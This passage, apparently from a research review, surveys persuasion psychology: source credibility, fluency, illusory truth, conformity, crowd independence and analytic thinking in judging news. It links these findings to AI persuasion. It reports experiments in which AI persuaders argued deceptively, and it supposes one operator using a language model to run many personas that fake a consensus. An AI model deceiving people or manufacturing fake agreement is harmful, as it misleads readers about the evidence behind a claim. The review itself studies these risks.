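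In the model, "ability" usually means a clear message, topic knowledge or freedom from distraction, rather than intelligence. Petty and Cacioppo mention cognitive skills when discussing how children develop, suggesting that children rely on rules such as "my mother knows what's right" until they can analyse arguments better. Kruglanski and Thompson divide ability into the knowledge a person can draw on and the attention they have available. By attention they mean how alert or overloaded the person is at the time, which can change within minutes.

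Distraction is the easiest of these to study because researchers can assign it at random. In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, which Kruglanski and Thompson recount, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less persuasive. If low intelligence works like a permanent distraction, less able people should show the same pattern. That would match what the Yale group expected of intelligence.

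The comparison between distraction and lower cognitive ability is plausible, but it remains an analogy. A distracted student still has a student's vocabulary and reasoning skills, and knows that they missed some of the argument. Someone who misunderstands an argument may not realise it, and so may see no need to fall back on a cue. Petty and colleagues thought that relevance had probably worked by changing motivation in their experiment. The classic tests show that people use cues more when they care less or can't concentrate. This supports the first link only indirectly, because it leaves open how far the same is true of people who score lower on intelligence tests.

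### How much a trusted source adds

Kumkale and colleagues pooled the research on source credibility, which covers both expertise and trustworthiness. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* gives their result for attitudes measured immediately after the message. The effect was d = 0.35 if every study estimates the same true effect, and 0.42 if the true effect can vary between studies. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a difference of about 9 or 10 points.

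This effect is modest by psychologists' conventions but would be large in a political campaign. Kumkale and colleagues found that it depended on how much people already knew, how strong their attitudes were and how long the researchers waited before measuring them. The elaboration likelihood model gives reasons to expect all three to matter. An expert's name should influence people less when they can judge the arguments themselves or have already made up their minds. An opinion based on a name should also fade sooner than one based on reasons, as it did in Chaiken's follow-up.

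In 1985, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker reported similar evidence about how attitudes fade. Some students got strong arguments for a policy from a prestigious source, and others got weak arguments from an unprestigious one. The first group's more favourable attitude was still there 10 to 14 days later among students whose own university was considering the policy, but not among those who read about a distant university. Kruglanski and Thompson object that the source and the arguments always varied together, so nobody can tell which produced the lasting opinions.

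People also have to notice a cue for it to work. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* describes a field study in a university residence, where signs encouraged people to take the stairs. It made no difference whether the signs cited a doctor and the *New England Journal of Medicine* or a student and Facebook. Residents may not have read far enough to see the source, or they may have trusted all the signs equally because the residence office had approved them.

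### Is an expert's word an argument?

Both models treat a cue as a substitute for evidence, but Kruglanski and Thompson argue that it is a kind of evidence. In one of their examples, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that household use of freon destroys the ozone layer and should therefore be banned. One listener believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, learns that freon does so, and concludes that it should be banned. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid, learns that Dr Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion. Both listeners combine a general belief with a new fact. Kruglanski and Thompson call their theory the unimodel because they see persuasion as one process that can use different kinds of evidence.

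Kruglanski and Thompson have to explain why the 1981 experiment and others like it found such different results for sources and arguments. They argue that the researchers made the source easier to take in, and that people who don't care much will naturally use whatever is quick. In the 1981 experiment, a short statement described the source, the Carnegie Commission, while the eight arguments came afterwards and took up a whole recording. Kruglanski and Thompson looked at 13 leading studies and judged the cue easier to process in every one.

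To test this, they made the information about the source long. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page CV of a Mr Whittaker, followed by his letter in favour of comprehensive exams. In one version of the CV he worked on university curricula, and in the other on physical education for elementary school pupils. In a second experiment, all the students were told the exam might be introduced at their own university, and half had to remember a nine-digit number while reading. The table gives average attitudes on a scale from −4 to 4.

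| | Expert CV | Inexpert CV | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, exam elsewhere | −0.54 | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| First experiment, exam at own university | 0.22 | −0.95 | 1.17 |
| Second experiment, number to remember | 0.13 | 0.87 | −0.74 |
| Second experiment, no number | 0.71 | −0.74 | 1.45 |

Expertise made a significant difference only to students who had something at stake and could concentrate, which is the opposite of what Petty and colleagues found. In a third experiment, which added a two-sentence version of the CV, distraction reduced the effect of expertise only when the CV was long.

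The article drew fifteen commentaries, including ones by Petty and by Chaiken with their colleagues, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). The original models can explain the new results. In Petty and Cacioppo's version, the same fact can be a cue for one person and an argument for another. For example, the good looks of the person in an advertisement are a cue if the product is a car, but may be evidence if it is a beauty product. In Chaiken's version, an expert source can make people read the arguments more favourably. Whittaker's letter mixed four fairly weak arguments with two strong ones, so an expert source could easily have had this effect. But a theory that lets one fact play several roles can fit almost any result, which makes it harder to test.

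The dispute matters for the first link because, if Kruglanski and Thompson are right, people of lower ability will rely more on whatever is easiest to process, whether or not it is a cue. A job title and a short, clear argument are both easy to process, while a long CV is not. If an expert's word counts as evidence, relying on it is also less obviously a failure of reasoning.

### A test with AI

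Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues saw language models as a way to test these theories, because a model can hold thousands of conversations in a consistent style. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In May 2024 they used it to try to change Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) and school education (1,819 people), and it always argued against the person's existing position.

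Some people read a single generic message, and others read one that the model had tailored to their traits and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. The last group had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the persuader asks questions to draw out people's own reasons for changing. The control groups received no persuasion. Argyle and colleagues expected conversation to make people think more about the issue, and so to persuade them more than a message would. They predicted the motivational interview would work best and the generic message worst.

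Most treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, but their effects did not follow the predicted order. The generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any added benefit from conversation was probably small.

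Argyle and colleagues suggest that established theories of elaboration may need to be revised or even replaced, though they caution against reading too much into short survey conversations. Their result is less damaging to Petty and Cacioppo's own model than this suggests. In that model, thinking more makes people more sensitive to the quality of an argument, and it increases persuasion only if the argument is strong. The 1981 experiment found almost no difference in average agreement between students with a lot at stake and those with little. To test the same trade-off, Argyle and colleagues would have needed to give some people weak arguments or vary the source's apparent expertise. They did neither, and they deliberately kept the core arguments similar across treatments.

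GPT-4 was about as persuasive with one generic message as with six turns of debate. This null result counts more heavily against a popular simplification of the model, in which getting people to engage with an argument is persuasive in itself, than against the model. People may have thought just as hard about the single message. The model also predicts that opinions last longer after more thought, but the survey measured them only at the end of a single session.

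## Easy reading, repetition and majority opinion

The experiments of the 1980s mostly varied who was speaking. People can see and question a title or a famous name, but they are less likely to notice how smoothly a text reads or that they have met a claim before. Smooth writing and repetition both make a claim seem truer, and language models can produce smooth text and repeat a claim endlessly at almost no cost.

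### Easy reading

Psychologists use the term fluency for how easily people take in a message. Much of it comes from how the message looks or sounds, which has little to do with whether its claims are true. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, mention the contrast between text and background, the legibility of fonts and handwriting, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

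Reber and Schwarz (1999) reported an early experiment on contrast in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They had 229 undergraduates judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements were in red or blue, which stand out against the white screen, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. The students called the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones true more often than that.

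The effect was small (d = 0.13), equivalent to about 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Even a small effect is surprising, because the colour of the letters has no bearing on whether a statement about geography is true. The usual explanation is that people notice that a statement was easy to take in, don't know why, and treat the ease as a sign that the statement is true.

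A decorative photo can have a similar effect, which psychologists call truthiness. A claim about a celebrity may seem truer next to their picture, even if the picture contains no evidence for it. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020) found very little evidence that the effect of such photos depends on how much people enjoy thinking.

AI-generated text is not always easier to read than what people write. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared messages by AI persuaders with messages by people who were paid to persuade. The AI's messages were more persuasive, even though they were much longer and had more complex sentences and more difficult words. These measures miss some of what makes a text flow, such as a clear order of ideas. Still, the result complicates the inference from McGuire's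 model that AI could have a special advantage with less able people by making hard arguments easy. A language model can write simply, but this advantage would appear only when it does.

### Repetition

Repetition is a more powerful way to make a claim easy to process. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 claims about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, and asked how confident they were that each was true or false. The claims were plausible but too obscure for most students to know the answer. The students rated claims in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some claims appeared in every session, and students' belief in those rose, whether they were true or false. Their belief in the other claims didn't change.

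Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies of it in 2010 and found an effect of d = 0.49, nearly four times the effect of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment. It is slightly larger than Kumkale and colleagues' figures for a trusted source (0.35 to 0.42), but that comparison is rough because the repetition studies mostly used trivia, on which people have no opinion to defend.

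The most widely accepted explanation for why people believe repeated statements more is fluency. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and that ease makes it seem truer. Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a related explanation in 2017. Someone who reads that Van Gogh painted *Starry Night* in Saint-Rémy links the painter, the painting and the town in memory. When the sentence comes up again, its parts already fit together, and the reader takes the fit as a sign of truth.

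### When people know the answer

In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to accept statements even when they contradicted what people knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition had this effect only when people didn't know the answer. Later studies found it even when people had just learned which answer was correct, and for news headlines that went against their politics.

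Fazio's team compared two accounts of how this could happen. In one, people look for an answer in memory first, and go by fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, people who find a statement fluent call it true without consulting their memory. Let *K* be the chance that someone finds the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that they go by fluency, and *G* the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the two accounts give

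$$P(\text{"true"}) = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G] \quad \text{(knowledge first)}$$

$$P(\text{"true"}) = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G \quad \text{(fluency first)}$$

Suppose someone has a 90% chance of recalling that a statement is false, and answers "true" because it feels fluent 20% of the time if it is new and 30% if it is repeated. When they use neither knowledge nor fluency, they guess "true" half the time. If they use knowledge first, repetition raises the chance of a "true" answer only from 6% to 6.5%. If they use fluency first, it raises the chance from 24% to 33.5%. Falsehoods that people can easily recognise are therefore the best test of which account is right.

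Fazio's team concluded that people rely on fluency before knowledge, but *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It improved the knowledge-first model, mainly by accounting for how true statements bring relevant knowledge to mind better than false ones do. The improved model performed about as well as the fluency-first model on seven existing datasets.

Two new experiments favoured the knowledge-first model. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd falsehoods after reading half of them. Knowledge weakened the effect of repetition but didn't remove it. The effect was d = 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the absurd ones.

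In the other experiment, 126 people read a hint before each statement. Before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for instance, some read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Relevant hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, although neither fitted well. The dispute about which process comes first is unresolved, but both sides' data show that people are somewhat more likely to accept a falsehood they have seen before, even when they have the right answer available.

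### Ability and the repetition effect

If people of lower cognitive ability rely more on cues, repetition should work better on them. *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies that tested this directly. Four research groups ran them, with 2,196 people in all.

In theory, cognitive ability could either weaken or strengthen the effect of repetition on belief. More able people might be less affected because they check their first impressions, or more affected because they take in more of a statement the first time and remember it better, which should make it feel more familiar when repeated. McGuire's model has a similar tension between reception and yielding.

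Three of the studies included an intelligence test. In one, students had 12 minutes to solve up to 45 reasoning problems. In the other two, online workers matched 50 words to four pictures. Everyone read 20 trivia statements, half of them false, and then judged 20 statements, ten of which they had already seen. The students judged the statements about a week later, and the online workers did so in the same session.

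| People | Ability test | Repeated statements judged true | New statements judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 psychology students | Reasoning | 64% | 42% |
| 200 online workers | Vocabulary | 66% | 57% |
| 199 online workers | Vocabulary | 72% | 56% |

Repetition worked in all three groups, and its effect was not significantly related to ability in any of them. De keersmaecker and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The combined results were about 21 times more likely if ability makes no difference than if it does.

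They found much the same for thinking style. Three studies, with 1,258 people, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, and their data favoured no relation by about 8 to 1. One of these used real and fake political headlines instead of trivia. Questionnaires about thinking style gave a few significant results in individual studies, but not when the team pooled them. People who described themselves as more rational thinkers were more affected by repetition in one study and less affected in another.

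People of lower cognitive ability don't seem to rely on repetition as a cue more than other people do. An AI that repeats a claim many times may well persuade more people, but there is no reason to expect this to increase its advantage among people of lower ability in particular.

The studies could have missed a small correlation with ability. A rough calculation suggests that luck accounts for more than half of the variation in scores, because each person's score came from only ten repeated and ten new statements. That would make any correlation with ability look about a third smaller than it is. With 606 people across the three ability studies, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily have gone unnoticed, though the studies would probably have detected a strong one.

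More recent work shows that people do differ in how much repetition affects them. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 200 judgements from each of 543 people over 33 days. The effect ranged from almost nothing in some people to large in others, and individuals stayed fairly consistent over time. A preference for fluency predicted a modest part of the difference. The 2020 studies suggest, however, that an intelligence test is a poor way to identify the people who are more susceptible.

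The trivia studies also removed an advantage that more able people probably have outside the laboratory, by using statements that hardly anyone could check from memory. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to know more, so repetition should sway them a little less when a falsehood contradicts something they know. They would lose that protection on a topic they knew nothing about.

### When repetition is a good sign

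Whether trusting a repeated claim is a mistake depends on cue validity, meaning how well a cue separates true claims from false ones. Repetition had no validity in these experiments because the researchers repeated as many false statements as true ones, so relying on it could not help anyone tell them apart.

The heuristic works better in everyday life. The question of which country Osorno is in has one true answer and nearly two hundred false ones, which people rarely assert. A sentence that someone has heard before is therefore much more likely to be true than one made up at random. De keersmaecker and colleagues similarly describe fluency as a cue that people are justified in using in most situations.

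The comparison with random sentences stops being useful once someone has a reason to spread a particular falsehood. Suppose that 80% of the claims on some topic are true, and that a reader meets 30% of the true ones twice but only 10% of the false ones. A claim that the reader has met twice is then 92% likely to be true:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.92$$

If a campaign repeats its false claims until the reader meets 60% of them twice, the share of repeated claims that are true falls to 67%, below the 80% for claims in general. Repetition is then evidence that a claim is false, even though the reader has done nothing differently.

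### Long and confident answers

AI answers also vary in length and in how sure they sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people treat these as signs of accuracy, using three language models' answers to difficult multiple-choice and trivia questions. The models are now old, but the experiment was about how people read the answers.

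In the main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers had the model write each answer in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34.

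Confident wording made people trust the answers much more. People also trusted answers with a short explanation more than those with none, and answers with a long explanation most of all. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, to see whether the extra text helped them judge. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 57% when people saw only the answer and the model's confidence, and 54% when they also read a long explanation. The difference between 57% and 54% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

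In the AI experiment, longer text raised trust without making people better at spotting errors. This resembles the 1984 finding that people who weren't examining a message closely agreed more when it had nine arguments instead of three. But people in the AI experiment were trying to judge accuracy. They couldn't do it well because they didn't know the subjects, so they couldn't check the explanations and got little help from them.

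Other experiments have found the same problem with explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the incorrect ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on the incorrect predictions at least as much as on the correct ones, and did not make decisions more accurate on average.

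Confident wording also persuades people in more than one language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) showed bilingual people hard questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and the beginning of a model's reply to each. When the reply sounded confident, people relied on it between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, multiplying these rates by how often the model was overconfident gave a 7% to 12% risk of misplaced reliance.

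A citation can mislead in a similar way, because although it helps readers who follow the link, others may treat it as just another cue to trust the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes research in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when the sources gave the answer little support.

Relying on an AI's answers can still be reasonable. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers and colleagues' study, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. These people knew too little to improve on the AI, so relying on it did not make them less accurate.

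Whether extra trust does harm depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation leads someone to follow an AI on ten more questions, five of which they would have answered correctly alone. They gain four correct answers if the AI gets nine of the ten right, but lose one if it gets only four right. In a persuasion experiment, however, a model's good record at answering questions offers little protection, because the researchers usually choose the conclusion and tell the model to argue for it.

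Confidence can also become a valid cue if the model's wording matches the probability it assigns to its answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time. The models' usual explanations conveyed little of this information, and people who read them could tell right answers from wrong ones only about 60% of the time. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the probability, people were better at judging whether the model was right, but their own choices did not become more accurate.

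A persuader has the opposite incentive, to sound sure regardless. In the comparison with paid humans, the AI persuaders expressed more conviction and hedged less. People may have tired of this style, since the AI became less persuasive over successive questions while the human persuaders did not. But people also grew warier of the AI after resisting one of its deceptive arguments, so its tone may have had little to do with the decline.

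The AI-answer experiment also shows why these results can't settle whether the first link exists. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of each subject, but didn't give them an intelligence test. Almost everyone in the experiment lacked the knowledge the questions required. More able people may discount length or confidence when they know a little about a subject, while less able people may not.

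### Agreeing with the group

In the best-known experiments on majority opinion, Solomon Asch asked groups in the 1950s to say which of three lines was the same length as another. The task was easy. Only one person in each group was a real participant, and the rest were actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, participants went along with about a third of these wrong answers, and three-quarters of participants did so at least once.

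Asch was troubled that "reasonably intelligent and well-meaning young people are willing to call White Black". But two-thirds of the answers were independent of the majority, and a quarter of the participants never gave in to it. Asch was just as interested in what allowed people to resist.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, collected 133 studies from 17 countries that used the same task. They found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries whose cultures emphasize the group over the individual. Single experiments were a poor guide to such differences. One of Asch's own results had a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, so an exact repeat could easily have given a different result that looked like a change in society.

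Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment and got an error rate of 33%, almost exactly Asch's figure. FORRT's replication database entry, *Studies of independence and conformity*, lists a 2019 study from Bosnia and Herzegovina that found 35.4%. These results don't contradict the decline that Bond and Smith reported, because that decline was in American studies.

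Franzen and Mader placed each of their 210 participants in a group with five actors, and paid some of them for correct answers. Payment reduced conformity, lowering the error rate to 25%. When groups responded to political statements, the conformity rate was 38%. The study found no convincing relationship between intelligence and conformity, contrary to what McGuire's model would suggest.

Bond and Smith cite the psychologist Serge Moscovici's view that majorities mostly produce compliance, in which people agree in public but keep their own opinion in private. This is especially plausible when the task is judging the length of lines, since participants could see the right answer. It may be less true of politics or medicine, where people are often unsure and the group's view is real information. Asch-type experiments can't easily distinguish compliance from a change of belief, and only a change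 of belief is persuasion in the usual sense.

### When a majority is evidence

Following a majority can be a good strategy. Suppose each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they all decide independently. A majority of 5 people is right 68% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Larger groups do better because different people make different errors, which tend to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the general result in 1785.

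Condorcet's result assumes that people judge independently. If 100 of the 101 people repeat what the first one said, the group is right only as often as that person, 60% of the time, and adding more people who repeat the same answer doesn't help. The result also assumes that each person is right more often than not. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 independent people is right about 2% of the time.

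Most real groups lie somewhere between full independence and pure copying. For numerical estimates, statisticians express this as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. If *n* people make equally good estimates and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, that number is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If the errors in 100 people's estimates have a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, the average of those estimates is only as accurate as the average from about nine independent people. If the correlation is 0.5, it is only as accurate as the average from two. The average estimate of a crowd that has read the same newspaper may therefore be much less accurate than the crowd's size suggests.

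People can stop judging independently even when each of them behaves sensibly. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question one after another, hearing the earlier answers, and each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should also say yes, even if their own impression is no, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. A hundred people may agree because of two people's impressions. Economists call this an information cascade.

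Someone who sees only the final count can't tell whether a hundred people judged separately or followed one another in a cascade. The heuristic "most people think so" is sound in the first case and nearly worthless in the second, so using it well requires knowing where the opinions came from. Even a very able person may lack that information.

### AI-made consensus

The consensus in Asch's groups was manufactured, since one experimenter chose the wrong answer and the actors all gave it. This was expensive because each participant needed a room full of actors. With a language model, one person could cheaply run a hundred online accounts with different names, life stories and writing styles, all supporting the same claim.

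The evidence looks strong to a reader who thinks the accounts belong to separate people. If ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time all agree on a yes-or-no question, and nothing else favours either answer, they are right about 98% of the time. Ten accounts controlled by one operator provide at most as much evidence as one person, and none if the operator chose the claim for its usefulness rather than its truth.

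Identical wording used to be a sign that many accounts had a single source. A model can easily word the same claim in a hundred ways, so this check becomes much less useful. Readers would also see the claim repeatedly, which could add to the effect of an apparent majority. However, De keersmaecker and colleagues repeated their statements word for word, so their results don't show how much of the repetition effect would remain if the statements were reworded. If some real people were convinced and passed the claim on, part of the majority would become genuine, though still not independent.

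Asch, Franzen and Mader, and the studies in Bond and Smith's review measured how often people go along with others in the same room, so the 33% for lines and the 38% for politics are not forecasts for AI personas. Strangers on a screen exert less social pressure than a group face to face, and nobody has to answer them aloud. But people reading at home may be uncertain about the topic and have no reason to suspect a trick, so they could be more inclined to treat the majority opinion as evidence.

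An experiment on this would need to vary the number of supporters while keeping the arguments the same, and ask for people's opinions in private. To test the fourth link, it would also need an intelligence test and a comparison with fake accounts run by humans. The AI advantage in such an experiment might well be zero, because if readers respond to the number of supporters, it makes no difference whether a model or a person wrote the posts. AI would still matter because an operator could reach far more people for the same money, but a comparison of opinion change per reader wouldn't detect that.

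AI can also make people's opinions less independent without any deception. If ten friends separately ask the same chatbot about a drug and then compare notes, they may find that they all agree. Each may sincerely feel that they looked into it themselves, but their agreement provides little more evidence than one answer from the chatbot.

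## Analytic thinking and false beliefs: the studies of the 2010s and after

Repetition and group pressure seem to affect people of different ability about equally. Ability plays a clearer part when people read meaningless sentences that sound deep and when they judge whether a news headline is true, two situations that psychologists have studied since about 2015. Researchers disagree about whether better reasoners keep their advantage when politics is involved.

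Most of these studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In a typical problem, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Someone who answers that the hammer costs $30 could catch the mistake by adding up, because the drill would then cost $330 and the two together $360. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, mention a study in which 65% of people gave the tempting answer to a similar problem about a bat and a ball. Newer versions include problems with no arithmetic. One asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second, and the answer is second, not first.

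### Profound-sounding nonsense

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied sentences that sound profound but have no content. The sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that combine fashionable words at random into grammatical sentences. People rated how profound each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

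The 279 Canadian students in the first study gave an average rating of 2.6, and about a quarter of them averaged more than 3, the score for "fairly profound". The second study had 187 American online workers and added some vague but genuine tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra. The table gives the correlations between people's ratings and their scores on other tests. A negative correlation means people with higher scores tended to find the sentences less profound.

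| | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.33 | – |
| Other problems with tempting wrong answers | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Vocabulary | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence | – | −0.27 |
| Numeracy | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Need for cognition | – | −0.13 |

Few studies of this kind include intelligence tests. In this one, they predicted the profundity ratings about as well as the tests of analytic thinking did. Need for cognition was not significantly related to the ratings. Vocabulary correlated with them at −0.37, which means that about 62 of every 100 people with below-median vocabulary scores gave the nonsense above-median profundity ratings. Vocabulary may help directly, because someone who knows what "exponential" means can see that it adds nothing to a sentence about imagination.

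This is the closest so far to direct support for the first step in the argument, that less able people rely more on cues. But people who rate nonsense highly might rate everything highly. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in two further studies by adding motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". In the first, with 114 people, those who did better on the problems with tempting wrong answers distinguished more between the quotations and the nonsense (a correlation of 0.23). In the second, with 232 people, the better performers gave lower ratings to both, and the correlation with the distinction fell to 0.10, which was not significant.

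So some of the apparent skill at detecting nonsense was just a tendency to give low ratings. The comparison is also a little unfair to the sceptics, since it isn't obvious how profound the remark about the wet person is.

### Discernment and bias

The same problem arises with true and false news. Suppose one reader believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while another believes 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. If half the headlines are true, both readers are right 70% of the time. But if a study used only false headlines, the more sceptical reader would score 80% and the more trusting one 60%, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the sceptic was better at telling false headlines from true ones.

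Discernment is how well someone tells true claims from false ones. Bias, in this research, is a tendency to believe more of everything or less of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from the study of radar, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of true headlines that someone believes and *F* the share of false ones. Then

$$\text{discernment} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

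where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Both readers have a discernment of about 1.1. Their biases are +0.3 for the trusting reader and −0.3 for the sceptic.

Confusing the ability to tell true news from false with a tendency to call news false can make a useless remedy look effective. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, cite an analysis of a training exercise that seemed to help people spot false news but had only made them call more headlines false.

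### True and false headlines

Pennycook and Rand wanted to know why people believe fabricated political news. One theory is that people don't think enough, and another is that they engage in motivated reasoning, using their intelligence to defend what they would like to be true. If the motivated reasoning theory is right, people who think harder should be more likely to believe false stories that favor their own side.

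In January 2017 they showed 802 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts with a picture and a source. A third of the headlines suited Democrats, a third suited Republicans and the rest were not political. People rated each headline's accuracy and then answered seven reflection problems. That summer, a second study used much the same method with 2,644 people and 24 political headlines. The table gives the correlations between reflection scores and people's judgements of headlines that suited their own side.

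| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| First study, Trump supporters | −0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Second study, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Second study, Trump supporters | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

All four numbers in the first column are negative, whereas motivated reasoning predicts positive ones. People who scored higher on the test were less likely to believe false stories that suited them, although the −0.08 was not significant. Across all headlines, the correlation between reflection and discernment was 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, and it fell only slightly after adjusting for age, gender, education and political views. In the first study, it also held for headlines people had not seen before, so reflective people weren't simply remembering the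 news better.

Pennycook and Rand then examined each headline, using a separate group's ratings of how likely it was to be true. More reflective people were more sceptical of the implausible headlines and more trusting of the plausible ones, regardless of which party a headline favoured. Plausibility was a valid cue here because the people who invented the false stories wanted them to spread, and outrageous stories spread well. Relying on plausibility could mislead reflective readers when a false story is dull and believable, and a language model can write such stories as easily as outrageous ones.

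### Schooling compared with analytic thinking

Sultan and colleagues pooled the raw data from 31 American headline experiments, with 11,561 people and 256,337 judgements. On average, people judged 68% of headlines correctly. The figures below compare people two standard deviations apart, such as someone well above average and someone well below.

| | Difference in discernment | Difference in bias |
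|---|---|---|
| Analytic thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Education | 0.07 | 0.10 |

By a rough calculation, someone one standard deviation above average in analytic thinking would judge about 72% of headlines correctly, and someone one standard deviation below average about 63%. The same comparison for education gives a gap of about one percentage point, and the true gap could be zero. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to believe headlines in general, whereas more analytic people were less inclined to.

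School may still teach people something about judging news. Sultan and colleagues estimated both effects in a single model, so the figure for education compares people with the same reflection score. If schooling makes people more reflective, that benefit appears in the estimate for analytic thinking. In both of Pennycook and Rand's studies, education had a correlation of 0.13 with discernment before any adjustment. That is about half the figure for reflection, so education is a poor substitute for a reflection test in this kind of research. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) found a similarly weak relation in a pooled sample of 4,733 people from five countries. After adjustment for other characteristics, more educated people believed false claims about the virus very slightly more.

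Older people discerned better than younger ones, by 0.38, even though fluid intelligence usually declines with age. Sultan and colleagues suggest that older people may draw on a lifetime's knowledge, but warn that those who join online studies may be unusually familiar with the internet.

Carelessness could explain part of the link with analytic thinking. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading will do badly on both the reflection problems and the headlines. People from one recruitment website discerned better than people from another, by 0.60, and Sultan and colleagues suspect that attention was one reason. But random clicking doesn't explain the whole link, because Pennycook and Rand got similar results when they counted how often people gave the tempting wrong answer instead of how often they were right.

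### Skin cream and gun control

The best-known evidence that able people reason in defence of their own side comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, which included reflection problems. They then showed each person a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, the experiment tested a cream for skin rashes:

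| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were more likely to get worse than people who didn't. About 75% of users got better, compared with 84% of non-users. Two shortcuts lead to the wrong conclusion that the cream works. One is to notice that far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75). The other is to notice that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107).

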